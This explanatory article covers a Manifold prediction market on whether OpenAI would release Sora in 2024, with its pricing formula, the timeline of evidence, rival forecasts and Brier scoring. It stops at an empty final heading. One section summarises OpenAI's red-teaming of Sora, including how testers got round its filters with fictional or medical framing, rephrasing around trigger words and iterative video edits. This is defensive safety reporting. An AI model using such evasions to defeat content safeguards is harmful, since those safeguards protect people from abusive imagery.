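# The Manifold market on whether OpenAI would release Sora to the public in 2024

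## The question and how Manifold turns bets into a probability

In 2024, users of Manifold bet on whether OpenAI would release its video-making model Sora to the public that year. Manifold is a prediction market, where people buy YES shares, which pay out if a stated event happens, or NO shares, which pay out if it doesn't. They read the price of a YES share as the event's probability. OpenAI previewed Sora in February and launched it on 9 December 2024, so the market resolved YES and holders of YES shares were paid.

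Searches did not find the market's own page, so its creator, exact wording, opening and closing dates, number of traders, volume and resolution record are unconfirmed. Two similar questions are easy to mistake for it. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists one by a Manifold user called Predict, "When will the OpenAI Sora video generation model be released?", with 105 traders. Struct, a site that tracks trading, shows a contract with almost the same title on Polymarket, a separate platform where people bet real money.

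Sora turned written prompts into video. OpenAI revealed it on 15 February 2024 with several high-definition clips but no release date, according to PC Guide. *OpenAI Sora To Be Available To The Public Within The Year* (Chee, 2024) gave the maximum length as 60 seconds and noted that a single image could replace the text prompt. Only testers chosen by OpenAI could use the model, so everyone else had to judge it by OpenAI's own footage. 9to5Google's *OpenAI’s impressive ‘Sora’ text-to-video AI to be available publicly later this year* (2024) noted that this was still true in March. In late November, Goldman (2024) wrote in *Fortune* of only occasional demo videos since the first batch. A faster version, Sora Turbo, went on sale in December, and OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) presented it as the end of the research preview. OpenAI closed the web and app versions on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September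 as the end date for the API, the interface through which other software could call the model.

### Play money, and questions that users write and settle

Manifold's currency is mana (Ṁ), which its FAQ describes as play money that nobody can convert to cash. New users get Ṁ1,000 free and can buy more. The founders chose play money at launch partly because asking for a credit card keeps people away. In the launch post, co-founder James Grugett argued that forecasts would still be accurate because people who bet well have more mana for later bets, while people who bet badly lose influence.

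That argument depends on mana being scarce, and Manifold gives a fair amount of it away: up to Ṁ25 a day for an unbroken run of daily predictions, and Ṁ1,000 for referring a friend. Grugett, however, claimed only that the mechanism works as long as some of the players are trading to win. Some of those players are bots. Scott Alexander's newsletter *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) described Manifold as full of them, most of them simple programs that buy when a price falls low enough or trade away price gaps between near-identical markets. Because Manifold had several Sora questions open, the second kind of bot would tend to keep their prices in line.

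Anyone can write a question, and whoever writes it decides how it resolves. Grugett defended this by arguing that strictly objective criteria limit a site to narrow questions, and that even objective questions are far simpler to settle when one person is in charge. He acknowledged that a creator might be dishonest, or that a trader might disagree with the ruling and have "no recourse".

Manifold has since given traders some recourse. Its undated rules for moderators, published as a working document, let them correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong under the written criteria. If the creator's reading is even weakly defensible, it stands, and moderators may only comment. Moderators can also step in when a creator stops responding. If the outcome is obvious and the creator is still active, they post a reminder and wait a day. If the criteria are open to interpretation and the creator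 cannot be reached, three moderators must all agree on a reading. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* adds that creators should clarify vague criteria and should not exploit technicalities on their own questions. These rules leave the creator considerable discretion over a phrase like "release to the public", so a trader who bought shares in the Sora market was betting partly on how one person would read those words.

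Manifold's rules became tighter in spring 2024. The site was planning to add a form of real-money betting through the legal category of prize sweepstakes, and Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) that the money at stake would force stricter rules, including a ban on N/A resolutions. An N/A resolution cancels a market and returns everyone's stake, so anyone who had already sold shares at a profit loses that profit and sometimes ends up with a negative balance. Under the old rules a creator could resolve a market N/A alone, but under the current FAQ, only moderators and staff can. If the ban was in force by December, a creator who was unsure whether OpenAI's launch counted could not cancel the market and had to choose YES, NO or a percentage in between, which the FAQ discourages without a good justification.

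### The pricing formula

Manifold uses an automated market maker, a formula that sells shares from a pool and moves the price with each bet. Bettors therefore don't have to wait for someone to trade with, which could take days on a small question.

A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it does not, so one of each is always worth Ṁ1 in total. Manifold can therefore convert any mana it receives into equal numbers of YES and NO shares, and that mana will cover the payout under either outcome.

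Let the pool hold *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and suppose that someone bets *b* mana on YES. The bet adds *b* shares of each kind to the pool. The bettor then receives *s* YES shares, where *s* is whatever number brings the product of the two piles back to its old value:

(y + b − s) × (n + b) = y × n

Rearranging that gives s = y + b − yn/(n + b). The displayed probability is the price per share of a very small YES purchase, n/(y + n). A bet on YES shrinks the YES pile and enlarges the NO pile, which raises the probability, and a bet on NO does the reverse.

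The product rule above is the special case of a market that opens at 50%. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older document, gives the general rule for yes/no markets created after 15 March 2022. The formula holds constant the weighted geometric mean of the two piles, y^p × n^(1−p), where *p* is the probability that the creator chose at the start. The displayed probability is pn/(pn + (1−p)y), which equals *p* when the piles are equal.

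Manifold calls the formula Maniswap, after Uniswap, the cryptocurrency exchange that inspired it. Manifold (2022) used the same pricing function in a draft of a more elaborate system, which it had not built as of that December. The independent code library *prediction_market* on Docs.rs likewise turns a $10 order into 10 YES and 10 NO shares and works from the product of the pool. A user's October post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), says that yes/no markets still run on Maniswap. Since the formula was in use in both 2022 and 2025, it very probably priced the Sora market too, provided that was an ordinary yes/no market.

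### A worked bet

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares, which the Ṁ100 creation fee in the older documentation would have bought. The probability is 100/200, or 50%. A trader then bets Ṁ20 on YES.

The bet raises both piles to 120 shares. Their product has to return to 100 × 100 = 10,000, so the YES pile must fall to 10,000/120, or about 83.3. The trader gets the difference, about 36.7 YES shares. The pool now holds 83.3 YES and 120 NO, so the probability is 120/203.3, or about 59%.

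If the market resolves YES, the 36.7 shares pay Ṁ36.7, a profit of Ṁ16.7. If it resolves NO, they pay nothing and the trader loses the full Ṁ20. The average price was about Ṁ0.545 a share, between the 50% shown before the bet and the 59% shown after it, because each fraction of a share cost slightly more than the one before. So the bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 54.5%. A trader who puts it at exactly 59%, and who cares only about expected winnings, would stop at Ṁ20 because the next share would cost more than they think it is worth, which leaves the market's probability equal to their own estimate.

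The trader can sell before the market resolves. If later buyers push the probability to 80%, selling all 36.7 shares back to the pool would bring in about Ṁ28.4. That is a sure profit of Ṁ8.4, compared with a possible Ṁ16.7 from holding the shares. The sale would lower the probability to about 75%, so a fall in price can mean that a trader took a profit rather than that anyone has new doubts about the event.

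Fees would change the figures slightly. Under the fee schedule in the older guide, the market's creator would have received about Ṁ0.82 of the original bet as a commission.

If nobody else trades and the answer is YES, the trader's winnings come from whoever funded the pool. The pool's remaining 83.3 YES shares pay Ṁ83.3, which is Ṁ16.7 less than the Ṁ100 that went in. The funder has paid that difference to the trader for the information. Manifold's FAQ warns people who add mana to a pool that they should always expect to lose some of it.

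### Why a small bet can move a thin market

How far Ṁ20 moves the price depends on the size of the pool. The same bet, again starting from 50% and ignoring fees, gives these results:

| Shares of each kind in the pool | YES shares bought | Average price | Probability after the bet | Profit if YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34.3 | Ṁ0.583 | 66% | Ṁ14.3 |
| 100 | 36.7 | Ṁ0.545 | 59% | Ṁ16.7 |
| 500 | 39.2 | Ṁ0.510 | 52% | Ṁ19.2 |
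| 1,000 | 39.6 | Ṁ0.505 | 51% | Ṁ19.6 |

One modest bet shifts the forecast by 16 percentage points in the smallest pool and by one point in the largest, though the trader has the same information in both cases. A jump on a thinly traded question may therefore reflect news or a single person betting some spare mana, and you can't tell which from the chart alone.

A newcomer who bet the whole free Ṁ1,000 on YES in the 100-share pool would drive the probability from 50% to about 99%. This would be a very bad bet, risking Ṁ1,000 for a possible gain of Ṁ91. Anyone who still thought the true chance was 50% could bring the price back by betting about Ṁ91 on NO, and would then hold about 1,091 NO shares, each worth Ṁ1 if the event failed to happen. Correcting a badly wrong price costs little and pays well, but somebody has to notice it, which can take a while on an obscure question.

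Manifold has used subsidies to make its pools deeper. Under the *Guidance for running a market*, the company added Ṁ20 to a pool for each of the first 50 traders and Ṁ5 for each one after that, up to a cap, so a question with 50 traders gained Ṁ1,000 of depth. In spring 2024 it announced that it would drop the automatic payments and charge more to create a market instead. Under the plain product rule, adding mana can change the probability without anyone placing a bet. Adding 50 shares of each kind to the example pool after the Ṁ20 bet would lower the probability from 59% to 56%. Maniswap prevents this by adjusting *p*, here from 0.50 to about 0.53, which keeps the probability at 59%.

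Traders can also supply depth through limit orders, which are standing offers to bet at a stated probability. Manifold fills a new bet from these orders before using the pool. If someone in the worked example had left a large enough order to buy NO at 50%, the Ṁ20 would have bought 40 YES shares at Ṁ0.50 each without moving the probability.

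## From preview to launch: red-teaming, delay and the artists' leak

OpenAI's statements about Sora's release date in 2024 were hard to reconcile, so bettors had to decide which to believe. An event was evidence for a 2024 release if it was more likely in a year when OpenAI would launch Sora than in one when it would not.

By that standard the preview was ambiguous, because a company might do what OpenAI did either four months or two years before a launch. On *Sora*, the web page that introduced the model on 15 February, OpenAI gave access to red-teamers, who would try to make it produce harmful output, and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers, who would advise on making it useful for their work. OpenAI promised several safety steps before it put Sora in a product. It was less definite about whether it would release one, and planned to label the videos' origin "if we deploy the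 model in an OpenAI product". It also acknowledged faults in the model, such as showing a person biting a cookie that then has no bite mark.

Over the next few weeks, evidence emerged against a 2024 release. Bloomberg reported in late February that OpenAI had no release schedule. According to the AI news site The Decoder, OpenAI did not want to take safety risks in a year with so many elections, and the model was not technically ready. In one of Bloomberg's test clips, a parrot turned into a monkey. Tim Brooks, a research director on the Sora team, told the video reviewer Marques Brownlee in an undated interview that "we don't even have any current timelines" for a product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora will not be released "anytime soon"*. Still, ten months of the year remained, and companies often launch products within a year of having no date for them.

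### Murati's promise

In mid-March Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Sora would come out "definitely this year" and perhaps within "a few months", according to 9to5Google. Her on-the-record statement was the best evidence for YES that traders would get until December.

She also named two obstacles, cost and the election calendar. Sora was still "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and she wanted to bring the cost down to a similar level eventually. When the *Journal* asked whether she would be comfortable releasing Sora before the US vote in November, she called misinformation and harmful bias "a consideration" and said that OpenAI would not release anything it lacked confidence in when it came to elections (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern ahead of OpenAI's Sora*).

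Murati's worry about the election made a summer launch less likely but did not count heavily against a launch by 31 December. If OpenAI waited until Americans had voted on 5 November, it would still have eight weeks to keep her promise. However, traders might have to hold YES shares through months without news, and any further delay in the autumn could push the launch into 2025.

By June Murati sounded less sure. Swisher (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears*, asked her when Sora would be ready for the public, and she said OpenAI had no timeline yet. The company still had to work out the product's form and business model. She did not withdraw her March promise, but she passed up a clear chance to repeat it. This was stronger evidence against a 2024 release than Brooks's remark, because it came later and from the person who had set the date. But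 in the same answer Murati described early access for artists as OpenAI's usual process, which it had also followed with DALL-E before widening access, so Sora's long closed test did not mean that OpenAI had shelved it.

### What the red-teamers tested

From September, OpenAI had outside red-teamers testing Sora as a product with safeguards. This was probably better evidence of a coming launch than anything its executives said in public that autumn, since a company has little reason to keep testing a product's filters unless it expects people to use the product. Traders could not see this work, which OpenAI described in its *Sora System Card* (2024), a safety report published on launch day.

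The red-teamers were in nine countries and tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December. OpenAI thanked 20 of them by name, along with the data company Scale AI. An earlier round, at the start of 2024, used a version of the model without the safeguards planned for the product. Testing without safeguards can show what harm the model is capable of, while the autumn round could also show whether the filters worked.

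Testers tried to get Sora to produce sexual content, gore, self-harm, illegal material and misinformation, using both plain and disguised requests. They found that medical, science-fiction or fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further protections. Metaphor and suggestive wording also got past some filters. Through repeated attempts, testers could learn which words triggered a refusal and rephrase their requests to avoid them.

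Testers could also use video editing to get around Sora's safeguards. They could take the most worrying clip that Sora had allowed, feed it back in and develop it into something that no single prompt would have produced. Harmless uploads could also become erotic, violent or deepfake videos after a few changes. A filter that checks only the text of each request will miss this, because each step may look innocent.

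OpenAI responded by tightening its prompt filters, its lists of blocked words and the thresholds at which its classifiers reject a video. It also used a customised GPT model to check text, uploads and finished videos together in the seconds Sora took to make a clip. At launch it limited uploads of people's likenesses to a small group and barred users under 18. Sora would rewrite prompts that asked for the style of a living artist. To help trace videos, OpenAI added visible watermarks, an internal search tool and C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from.

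The results in the system card are good but come from small, controlled tests. OpenAI tested its safeguards against nudity and suggestive content on about 200 samples per category that should have been blocked. Checks on the prompt stopped 97.25% of them, and adding checks on the finished video raised this only to 97.59%, a difference of roughly one sample in 200. The filter for deceptive election content, the danger Murati had raised in March, caught 98% of the cases it should have caught, and about one in nine of the prompts it flagged was harmless. OpenAI ran that test on some 500 synthetic prompts, so it does not measure how well the filter would work against people determined to get around it.

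OpenAI used a classifier to keep real children out of uploaded images. It recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of under-18s, but it also flagged 323 of 1,050 cartoons and other fictional images of children, which OpenAI's policy allowed.

The artists were a separate, larger group: by OpenAI's count, more than 300 users in over 60 countries, who made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. OpenAI used these requests to improve the model's behaviour and its compliance with safety rules. Artists objected that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without one, while keeping the metadata.

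### Why Sora was late

In early September OpenAI told CNBC that Sora was still in research "due to conversations with policymakers". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo as the company courts Hollywood* linked this to the earlier worry about elections, though OpenAI had not said what the conversations were about. The company was also meeting film studios and talent agencies in Los Angeles. Four Chinese video models had appeared since February, and the American company Runway had released two. This competition gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, which was weak evidence for a 2024 release, but its CNBC statement was evidence against one.

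Murati, the executive who had promised a 2024 release, resigned on 25 September. Brice (2024) quoted her as wanting "time and space to do my own exploration", which had no obvious connection with Sora. It was unclear what her resignation meant for the release, but she would no longer be there to oversee it.

OpenAI gave its fullest public explanation of the delay on 31 October, when its executives answered questions on Reddit. NBC Los Angeles reported the exchange in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*. A user asked whether the delay was due to safety or to the computing power and time Sora needed. Kevin Weil, the product chief, replied that OpenAI had to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and "scale compute".

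Weil singled out impersonation as a safety concern. OpenAI could address much of that by restricting how users depicted real people's faces, without holding back the whole product. The US election, the most pressing date in Murati's March answer, would also be over in five days. Nobody outside the company could tell how the red-teaming was going.

Model quality had been a serious problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora reportedly gets an upgrade* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the February version took more than ten minutes to produce a clip. The filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds of clips to get one he could use, because characters, objects and styles kept changing. The Information's source said OpenAI was working on a faster and better version and collecting millions of hours of high-resolution footage to train it. Traders could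 take this as evidence that OpenAI was investing in a product, or that it might not finish in time.

In hindsight, Weil's word "perfect" overstated how good the model had to be before OpenAI would release it. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Sora often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions over longer clips. A trader who waited for those faults to be fixed before buying YES would not have bought before the launch.

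Computing capacity was harder to judge from outside. Altman, the chief executive, said in the same Reddit session that OpenAI faced "limitations and hard decisions" in dividing its computing power among projects and could not ship as many things at once as it wanted. It had to divide its chips between Sora and the reasoning models, which he was prioritizing. A faster version of Sora that needed less computation per video could serve more people on the same hardware. OpenAI could also launch with limited capacity by rationing use or charging for it.

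Altman also promised "some very good releases coming later this year", but said none would be called GPT-5. He did not say whether Sora would be among them. Together, the Reddit answers were ambiguous, and with two months left, a trader could reasonably have given more weight to Weil's list of unfinished work.

### The leak of 26 November

Four weeks later, some of the artists in the test programme opened Sora to everyone. As PR-Puppets, they put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and tools, and any visitor could type a prompt and receive a video. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, citing *The Washington Post*, put the group at around 20.

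The artists had shared access to Sora's API, not the model itself, so OpenAI could cut the connection and did so the same day, according to *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024). One user posted that the tool could make clips of up to ten seconds at 1080p (full high definition). The page worked for about three hours. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), an account by one of the organisers, reports 217 videos and long queues in that time.

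*DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, an open letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning using artists to persuade the world that Sora was useful for art. They wrote that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their Sora films screened, for compensation that the group called minimal next to the publicity OpenAI gained. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before a tester could share it. They were not against AI in art, and they recommended several open-source video tools. Seventeen artists and collectives signed by name, alongside anonymous testers. The letter also invited the public to sign, but the number who did is unconfirmed.

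OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and protections to work on first. A spokesperson told Goldman that taking part was voluntary and that testers did not have to give feedback or even use Sora. The company said that it gave the artists free access and would keep supporting them through grants and events. The artists had not claimed that they were coerced, but that OpenAI benefited from work it did not pay for. OpenAI's later account of how it used half a million requests supports at least the claim that it benefited. The artists would presumably have disagreed about how much free use of an expensive, unreleased model was worth to them, since only a small minority of those in the programme took part in the protest.

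OpenAI removed access for all the artists, not only those responsible for the leak, Quartz reported. It called the pause temporary while it investigated. For traders this was evidence against a 2024 release, because the investigation and a public quarrel with its own testers might have made OpenAI postpone a launch with five weeks of the year left. The artists wrote only of "a possible public release", so they had apparently not learned a date despite months of access.

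The leaked code, however, made a launch look more likely. The Decoder reported that the developer Tibor Blaho had examined it and found preset visual styles and several versions of Sora, including one labelled "turbo" that the page was probably using. This suggested that the faster version existed and that OpenAI had already given it to testers, which removed one of the main reasons for doubting a launch. Overall the leak was ambiguous on the day, but a trader who read about the code had better grounds for buying YES than one who read only about the protest. The market's criteria determined whether three hours of unauthorised access could itself count as a release.

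### Twelve days of launches

On 4 December OpenAI announced 12 livestreams over 12 days, starting the next day, with "a bunch of new things, big and small", according to the post quoted in Laptop Mag's *OpenAI is getting ready to release a slew of products*. Altman confirmed the series on stage at a *New York Times* conference but didn't say what it would include. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's 12 days of 'shipmas' include Sora and new reasoning model* reported that The Verge's sources expected Sora to be among the announcements.

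This was the strongest evidence yet for a 2024 release, but it was not conclusive. The report came from anonymous sources, and OpenAI planned to "launch or demo" something each day. If it had only demonstrated Sora again, the public would still have been unable to use it, as had been the case since February.

At a talk in London, Chad Nelson of OpenAI presented a new version of Sora that could start from text alone or from text with an image or existing video. The Decoder's *OpenAI signals imminent release of its Sora video generator* took the talk as a sign that the company was ready to release Sora, possibly as early as the following Monday. OpenAI launched Sora on Monday 9 December.

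## How the forecasts moved during 2024

Manifold's yes/no market probably reacted to some of this news, but searches found no price for the day it opened, mid-March (when Murati made her promise), the summer, the days around the artists' leak, early December or launch day. Without those prices, we can't tell whether the leak lowered the price or the leaked code raised it. Other forecasts of the same event are better documented, and they suggest that at the start of autumn many forecasters thought a 2024 release was less likely than not.

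### What remains of Manifold's Sora prices

*Mantic Monday 2/19/24* covered Manifold's Sora markets days after the preview but gave no price for a 2024 release. It reported that Manifold's probability that AI could make a pretty good full-length film by 2028 rose from about 30% to about 40%. Traders evidently became more optimistic about the technology, but this doesn't show when they expected OpenAI to release Sora to the public.

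Two stored copies of Manifold's AI forecast dashboard seem to include its separate market on the month of Sora's release, though without the title. The listed options start in February 2024, the month of the preview, and appear next to news about Sora.

The copy stored on 29 November, three days after the leak, has no price for December. It lists only February, March, April and May, at between 0.1% and 0.9% each. Those prices add up to 2.7%, although all four months had already passed without a release. Traders earn almost nothing by correcting such prices, so Manifold's figures near 0% and 100% are only rough.

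The copy stored on 15 December shows both 99% and 100% for December. OpenAI had launched Sora six days earlier, so these figures reflect a known outcome rather than a forecast.

Other Sora prices did change between the two copies. The chance that Sora would be the best text-to-video model rose from 61% to 71%, and the chance that it could make videos longer than ten minutes fell from 42% to 33%. Sora launched during that interval, but other news from those two weeks could also have moved the prices.

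### Kalshi's fall from 75% to 38%

The clearest recorded change was on Kalshi, a US-regulated platform where people bet dollars. On 12 August, Kalshi's traders gave Sora a 38% chance of launching before 2025, down from 75% when the contract opened in May, according to CoinDesk's *Kamala Harris Pulls Well Ahead of Trump on Polymarket* (2024).

CoinDesk suggested that computing costs might be to blame. It cited an estimate that serving the creators on TikTok and YouTube would take 720,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing $21.6 billion. It also suggested that traders might be worried about AI's strain on electricity grids. These were CoinDesk's own guesses, and it quoted no Kalshi traders to support them.

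The chip estimate is a poor explanation for the fall. CoinDesk had reported it earlier in the year, so traders may well have known about it when they paid 75 cents. The estimate also covers demand from an enormous group of users, but OpenAI could start with a much smaller one. CoinDesk noted that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had just released a video generator in China that limited how much each user could make.

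Murati's remark in June that OpenAI had no timeline could better explain the fall because it came between the two prices, but those prices are three months apart, so they don't show whether Kalshi's traders reacted to her or whether most of the fall came before she spoke. A falling price can also lead to more selling. In the same column, a Polymarket trader described people who had bought Donald Trump's election shares at a high price "dumping to get out" as the price fell. This could happen in any market, but nobody reported it in Kalshi's Sora contract.

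### How a deadline pulls the price down

The approaching deadline explains some of Kalshi's fall, even without any news. Each day without a release left less time for one by 31 December, which usually makes a release by then less likely.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that, for as long as Sora remains unreleased, OpenAI is equally likely to launch it on any given day. If the chance of getting through *T* days without a launch is *S*, the chance of getting through the last *t* of those days is S^(t/T), and the price should be:

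1 − S^(t/T)

CoinDesk did not give the day in May on which the contract opened. If it opened on 15 May, 230 days of the year remained, and a price of 75% meant a 25% chance of no launch in that time. On 12 August 141 days remained, so with the same daily chance of a launch, the price would have been 1 − 0.25^(141/230), or about 57%. An opening on 1 May would make that figure 55%, and one on 31 May would make it 60%. The shorter time remaining could therefore explain about half of the 37-point fall, but not the rest.

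If the model held and no news arrived for the rest of the year, the price would go on falling:

| Date | Days left in 2024 | Price if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 230 | 75% |
| 12 August | 141 | 57% |
| 1 October | 91 | 42% |
| 1 November | 60 | 30% |
| 1 December | 30 | 17% |
| 9 December | 22 | 12% |

These figures show that a trader who started the year's betting fairly confident of a release and learned nothing new could reasonably have put the chance at about one in eight on the morning OpenAI launched Sora. They are not Kalshi's actual prices after May.

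The model's main weakness is its assumption that a release was equally likely on every day. Murati had given traders a reason to think that OpenAI might wait until after the US election on 5 November. A trader who was sure of that would have learned nothing from a summer without a release, and should have kept the price near 75% until the vote and then cut it quickly over the last eight weeks. The more seriously Kalshi's traders took the election, the less of the fall to 38% can be explained by time passing without a release.

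The downward pull does not make NO shares a bargain, because the large gain to YES holders on the day of a launch balances their many small losses on quiet days. In the model, a trader who buys YES at 75% in mid-May has about a 42% chance of a launch before 12 August, which would pay in full, and about a 58% chance of still holding shares on that date, when they would be worth 57%. The weighted average of those two results is 75%, the same as the purchase price.

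Manifold's market on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before 2025, which had the same deadline, fell from 7% in the dashboard copy of 29 November to 2% in the copy of 15 December. The days remaining had halved, which would lower the price from 7% to 3.6% in the model. Traders had therefore become somewhat more doubtful than the passage of time alone would explain, although at prices this low one person's bet could account for the difference.

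### Polymarket's deadlines

Polymarket had a contract on the same event with the same deadline, but little of its price history is available. Struct reports $121,000 of trading by 368 people in 1,795 transactions, while Accrue reports $69,000. The two sites may define volume differently, for instance by counting the face value of shares or the dollars paid for them. The market was small by either figure. By comparison, CoinDesk reported nearly $150,000 of trading on whether Trump would post on X again before the election.

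Struct lists only the last 25 trades, with YES at 99.3 to 99.9 cents. One buyer spent about $7,040 on YES shares for a profit of about $7. Another trader paid 17 cents for 173 NO shares, which would have returned $173 if the contract had resolved NO. These trades almost certainly came after the launch, when the only thing left to bet on was whether Polymarket would accept it. They cannot show what Polymarket's traders expected in August, or in the days before the launch, when Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Sora Could Be Here This Week* raised the prospect of an imminent release.

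Polymarket's two contracts with earlier deadlines both resolved NO. Accrue lists $27,000 of trading on a release before May and $4,000 on one in June. Struct lists $5,000 and 50 traders for a contract with a deadline of 30 June, apparently the second of these, and shows the price of YES falling from 2 cents to a tenth of a cent in the last trades. Anyone who bet on June because Murati had said "a few months" lost, though her "definitely this year" proved correct. The two NO results were weak evidence about the 2024 contract, because OpenAI could still release Sora later in the year.

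### The Metaculus estimate

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities instead of placing bets. Its *FAQ* says the community prediction is based on the median of users' forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. In Metaculus' *When will OpenAI publicly release Sora, its text-to-video model?* (2024), which opened on 16 April, users forecast a date, so the chance of a 2024 release must be worked out from the spread of dates.

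A copy stored on 8 October 2024 had 15 forecasters. Its lower quartile was 22 December 2024 (a 25% chance of release by that day), and its median was 9 February 2025 (a 50% chance). The end of the year falls between those dates, so the forecast chance of a 2024 release was between 25% and 50%.

Linear interpolation narrows this down by assuming that the probability builds up evenly from one date to the other. There are 49 days between 22 December and 9 February, and 31 December is 9 days into that period:

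25% + (9/49) × 25% ≈ 29.6%

That is roughly 30%. The true figure may have been a little lower, since few companies launch a major product between Christmas and New Year.

The date of the forecast is less certain than the arithmetic. A stored copy can show an old version of a page, and a community prediction can stay unchanged for months if nobody updates it. A copy of this question stored on 23 February 2025 has exactly the same figures, including a lower quartile date that had passed two months earlier. The October forecast dates from 8 October at the latest, and it may be older.

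If the Metaculus estimate of 30% dates from early October, Metaculus users were slightly more optimistic than Kalshi's traders had been in August, when Kalshi's forecast was 38%. Assuming again that a release was equally likely on any day, the passing of time alone would have lowered Kalshi's forecast to about 25% by 8 October.

Later copies are odd. One with 20 forecasters has a median of 16 July 2025. In another, apparently from the second half of 2025, Metaculus shows the question still open, with 21 forecasters and an estimate later than 30 December 2025, although Sora had been on sale for months by then. Perhaps the forecasters thought the December launch did not meet the question's terms, or perhaps nobody had resolved the question yet. Scoring the Metaculus forecast as though the answer were YES is therefore an assumption.

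### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the Metaculus estimate of 30%, with a release in 2024, the score is:

(1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

| Forecast of a 2024 release | Probability | Brier score on a YES |
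|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, May | 75% | 0.06 |
| Kalshi, 12 August | 38% | 0.38 |
| Metaculus, 8 October or earlier | about 30% | 0.49 |
| Manifold's yes/no market | no price found | cannot be calculated |

One could give Manifold's release-month market a score of 0.0001 for its 99% on December, but that would reward it for reporting old news.

Kalshi did worse in August than in May, and Metaculus did worse than Kalshi had in either month. This doesn't show that Metaculus users were poor forecasters, because they were answering on a different date from Kalshi's traders. Kalshi's August price, carried forward to 8 October at 25%, would have scored 0.56. The traders who cut Kalshi's price had a good reason to do so, since the summer had passed without a launch.

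A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it does not. If 30% is the right probability, a forecaster who says 30% will average 0.21 over many such questions, while one who always says 75% will average 0.41, which is worse. On a single question that resolves YES, however, the 75% forecaster looks far better.

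Sora's launch is some evidence about who judged the chances better. A YES is 2.5 times as likely if the true chance was 75% as if it was 30%, so it should shift opinion moderately towards the optimists. But luck could easily have produced a YES in either case. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 100 separate questions a 30% chance each, the number that resolved YES would typically fall between about 21 and 39.

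Manifold states, in the standard company description on the page for *How much will it cost to generate 10 minutes of video*, a market about Sora's price, that its probabilities are within 4 percentage points of the truth on average. This is the company's own figure, and because it averages thousands of markets across the site, it can hide errors on small ones. It would be consistent with the yes/no market on Sora standing at either 20% or 80% the day before the launch.

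## Why the December launch counted as a public release

Manifold's yes/no market resolved YES, but the resolution date and whether commenters disputed the outcome are unconfirmed. The case for YES must therefore rest on what OpenAI launched and on the written rules of other markets about the same product.

### What OpenAI put on sale

OpenAI released Sora Turbo on 9 December as a separate product at sora.com and included it in the paid ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscriptions at no extra charge. Plus cost $20 a month and Pro $200, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that day. Free ChatGPT users could not make videos.

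Plus subscribers could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, a fairly low resolution, or fewer at 720p. Pro subscribers got ten times as much use, resolutions up to 1080p and clips of up to 20 seconds. A trader who had read OpenAI's billing page commented on Manifold's market about Sora's price that Plus clips could last only five seconds. At that length, 50 videos would total just over four minutes.

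Sora was available wherever ChatGPT was, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). OpenAI also left it out of ChatGPT's plans for organisations (Team, Enterprise and Edu). Under these terms, any adult in the United States could use Sora for $20.

### The pause in sign-ups

Many people couldn't sign up for Sora on launch day because so many tried to join that OpenAI stopped creating new accounts, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). In a notice on the site, which Lokmat Times reproduced, OpenAI attributed the pause to heavy traffic and asked anyone who had never logged in to "check back again soon".

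ChatGPT subscribers also had to set up a Sora account with a username and date of birth, users explained in *Sora account creation is temporarily unavailable*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The pause therefore kept out subscribers who had not yet done so. People who had created accounts in the first hours were already making videos, including some on the cheaper plan. Others had just paid for Pro but could not get in. One of them complained of "timezone luck", having been asleep when OpenAI made the announcement.

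It is unclear how long the pause lasted, because no source found gives the date sign-ups reopened for good. Account creation was still disabled days after the launch, according to EMARKETER's *Launch of OpenAI’s Sora faces traffic struggles, delayed access* (2024). Altman said that OpenAI had "significantly underestimated demand" and that it would take a while to give everyone access, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Launches Sora, Faces High Traffic and Sign Up Issues*. He also said that sign-ups would go on and off, so there may have been several short openings instead of one reopening.

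The person running another Manifold market, *How many of 10 distinct objects will Sora depict*, told traders that Sora was "available to use now" and linked to a video from a first attempt. The code in that link appears to be a ULID, a type of identifier that begins with an encoded time, which in this case decodes to 13 December, four days after the launch. This is weak evidence that sign-ups had reopened by then, at least briefly, because the person could also have created an account on launch day and not used it until later.

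### Three sets of criteria

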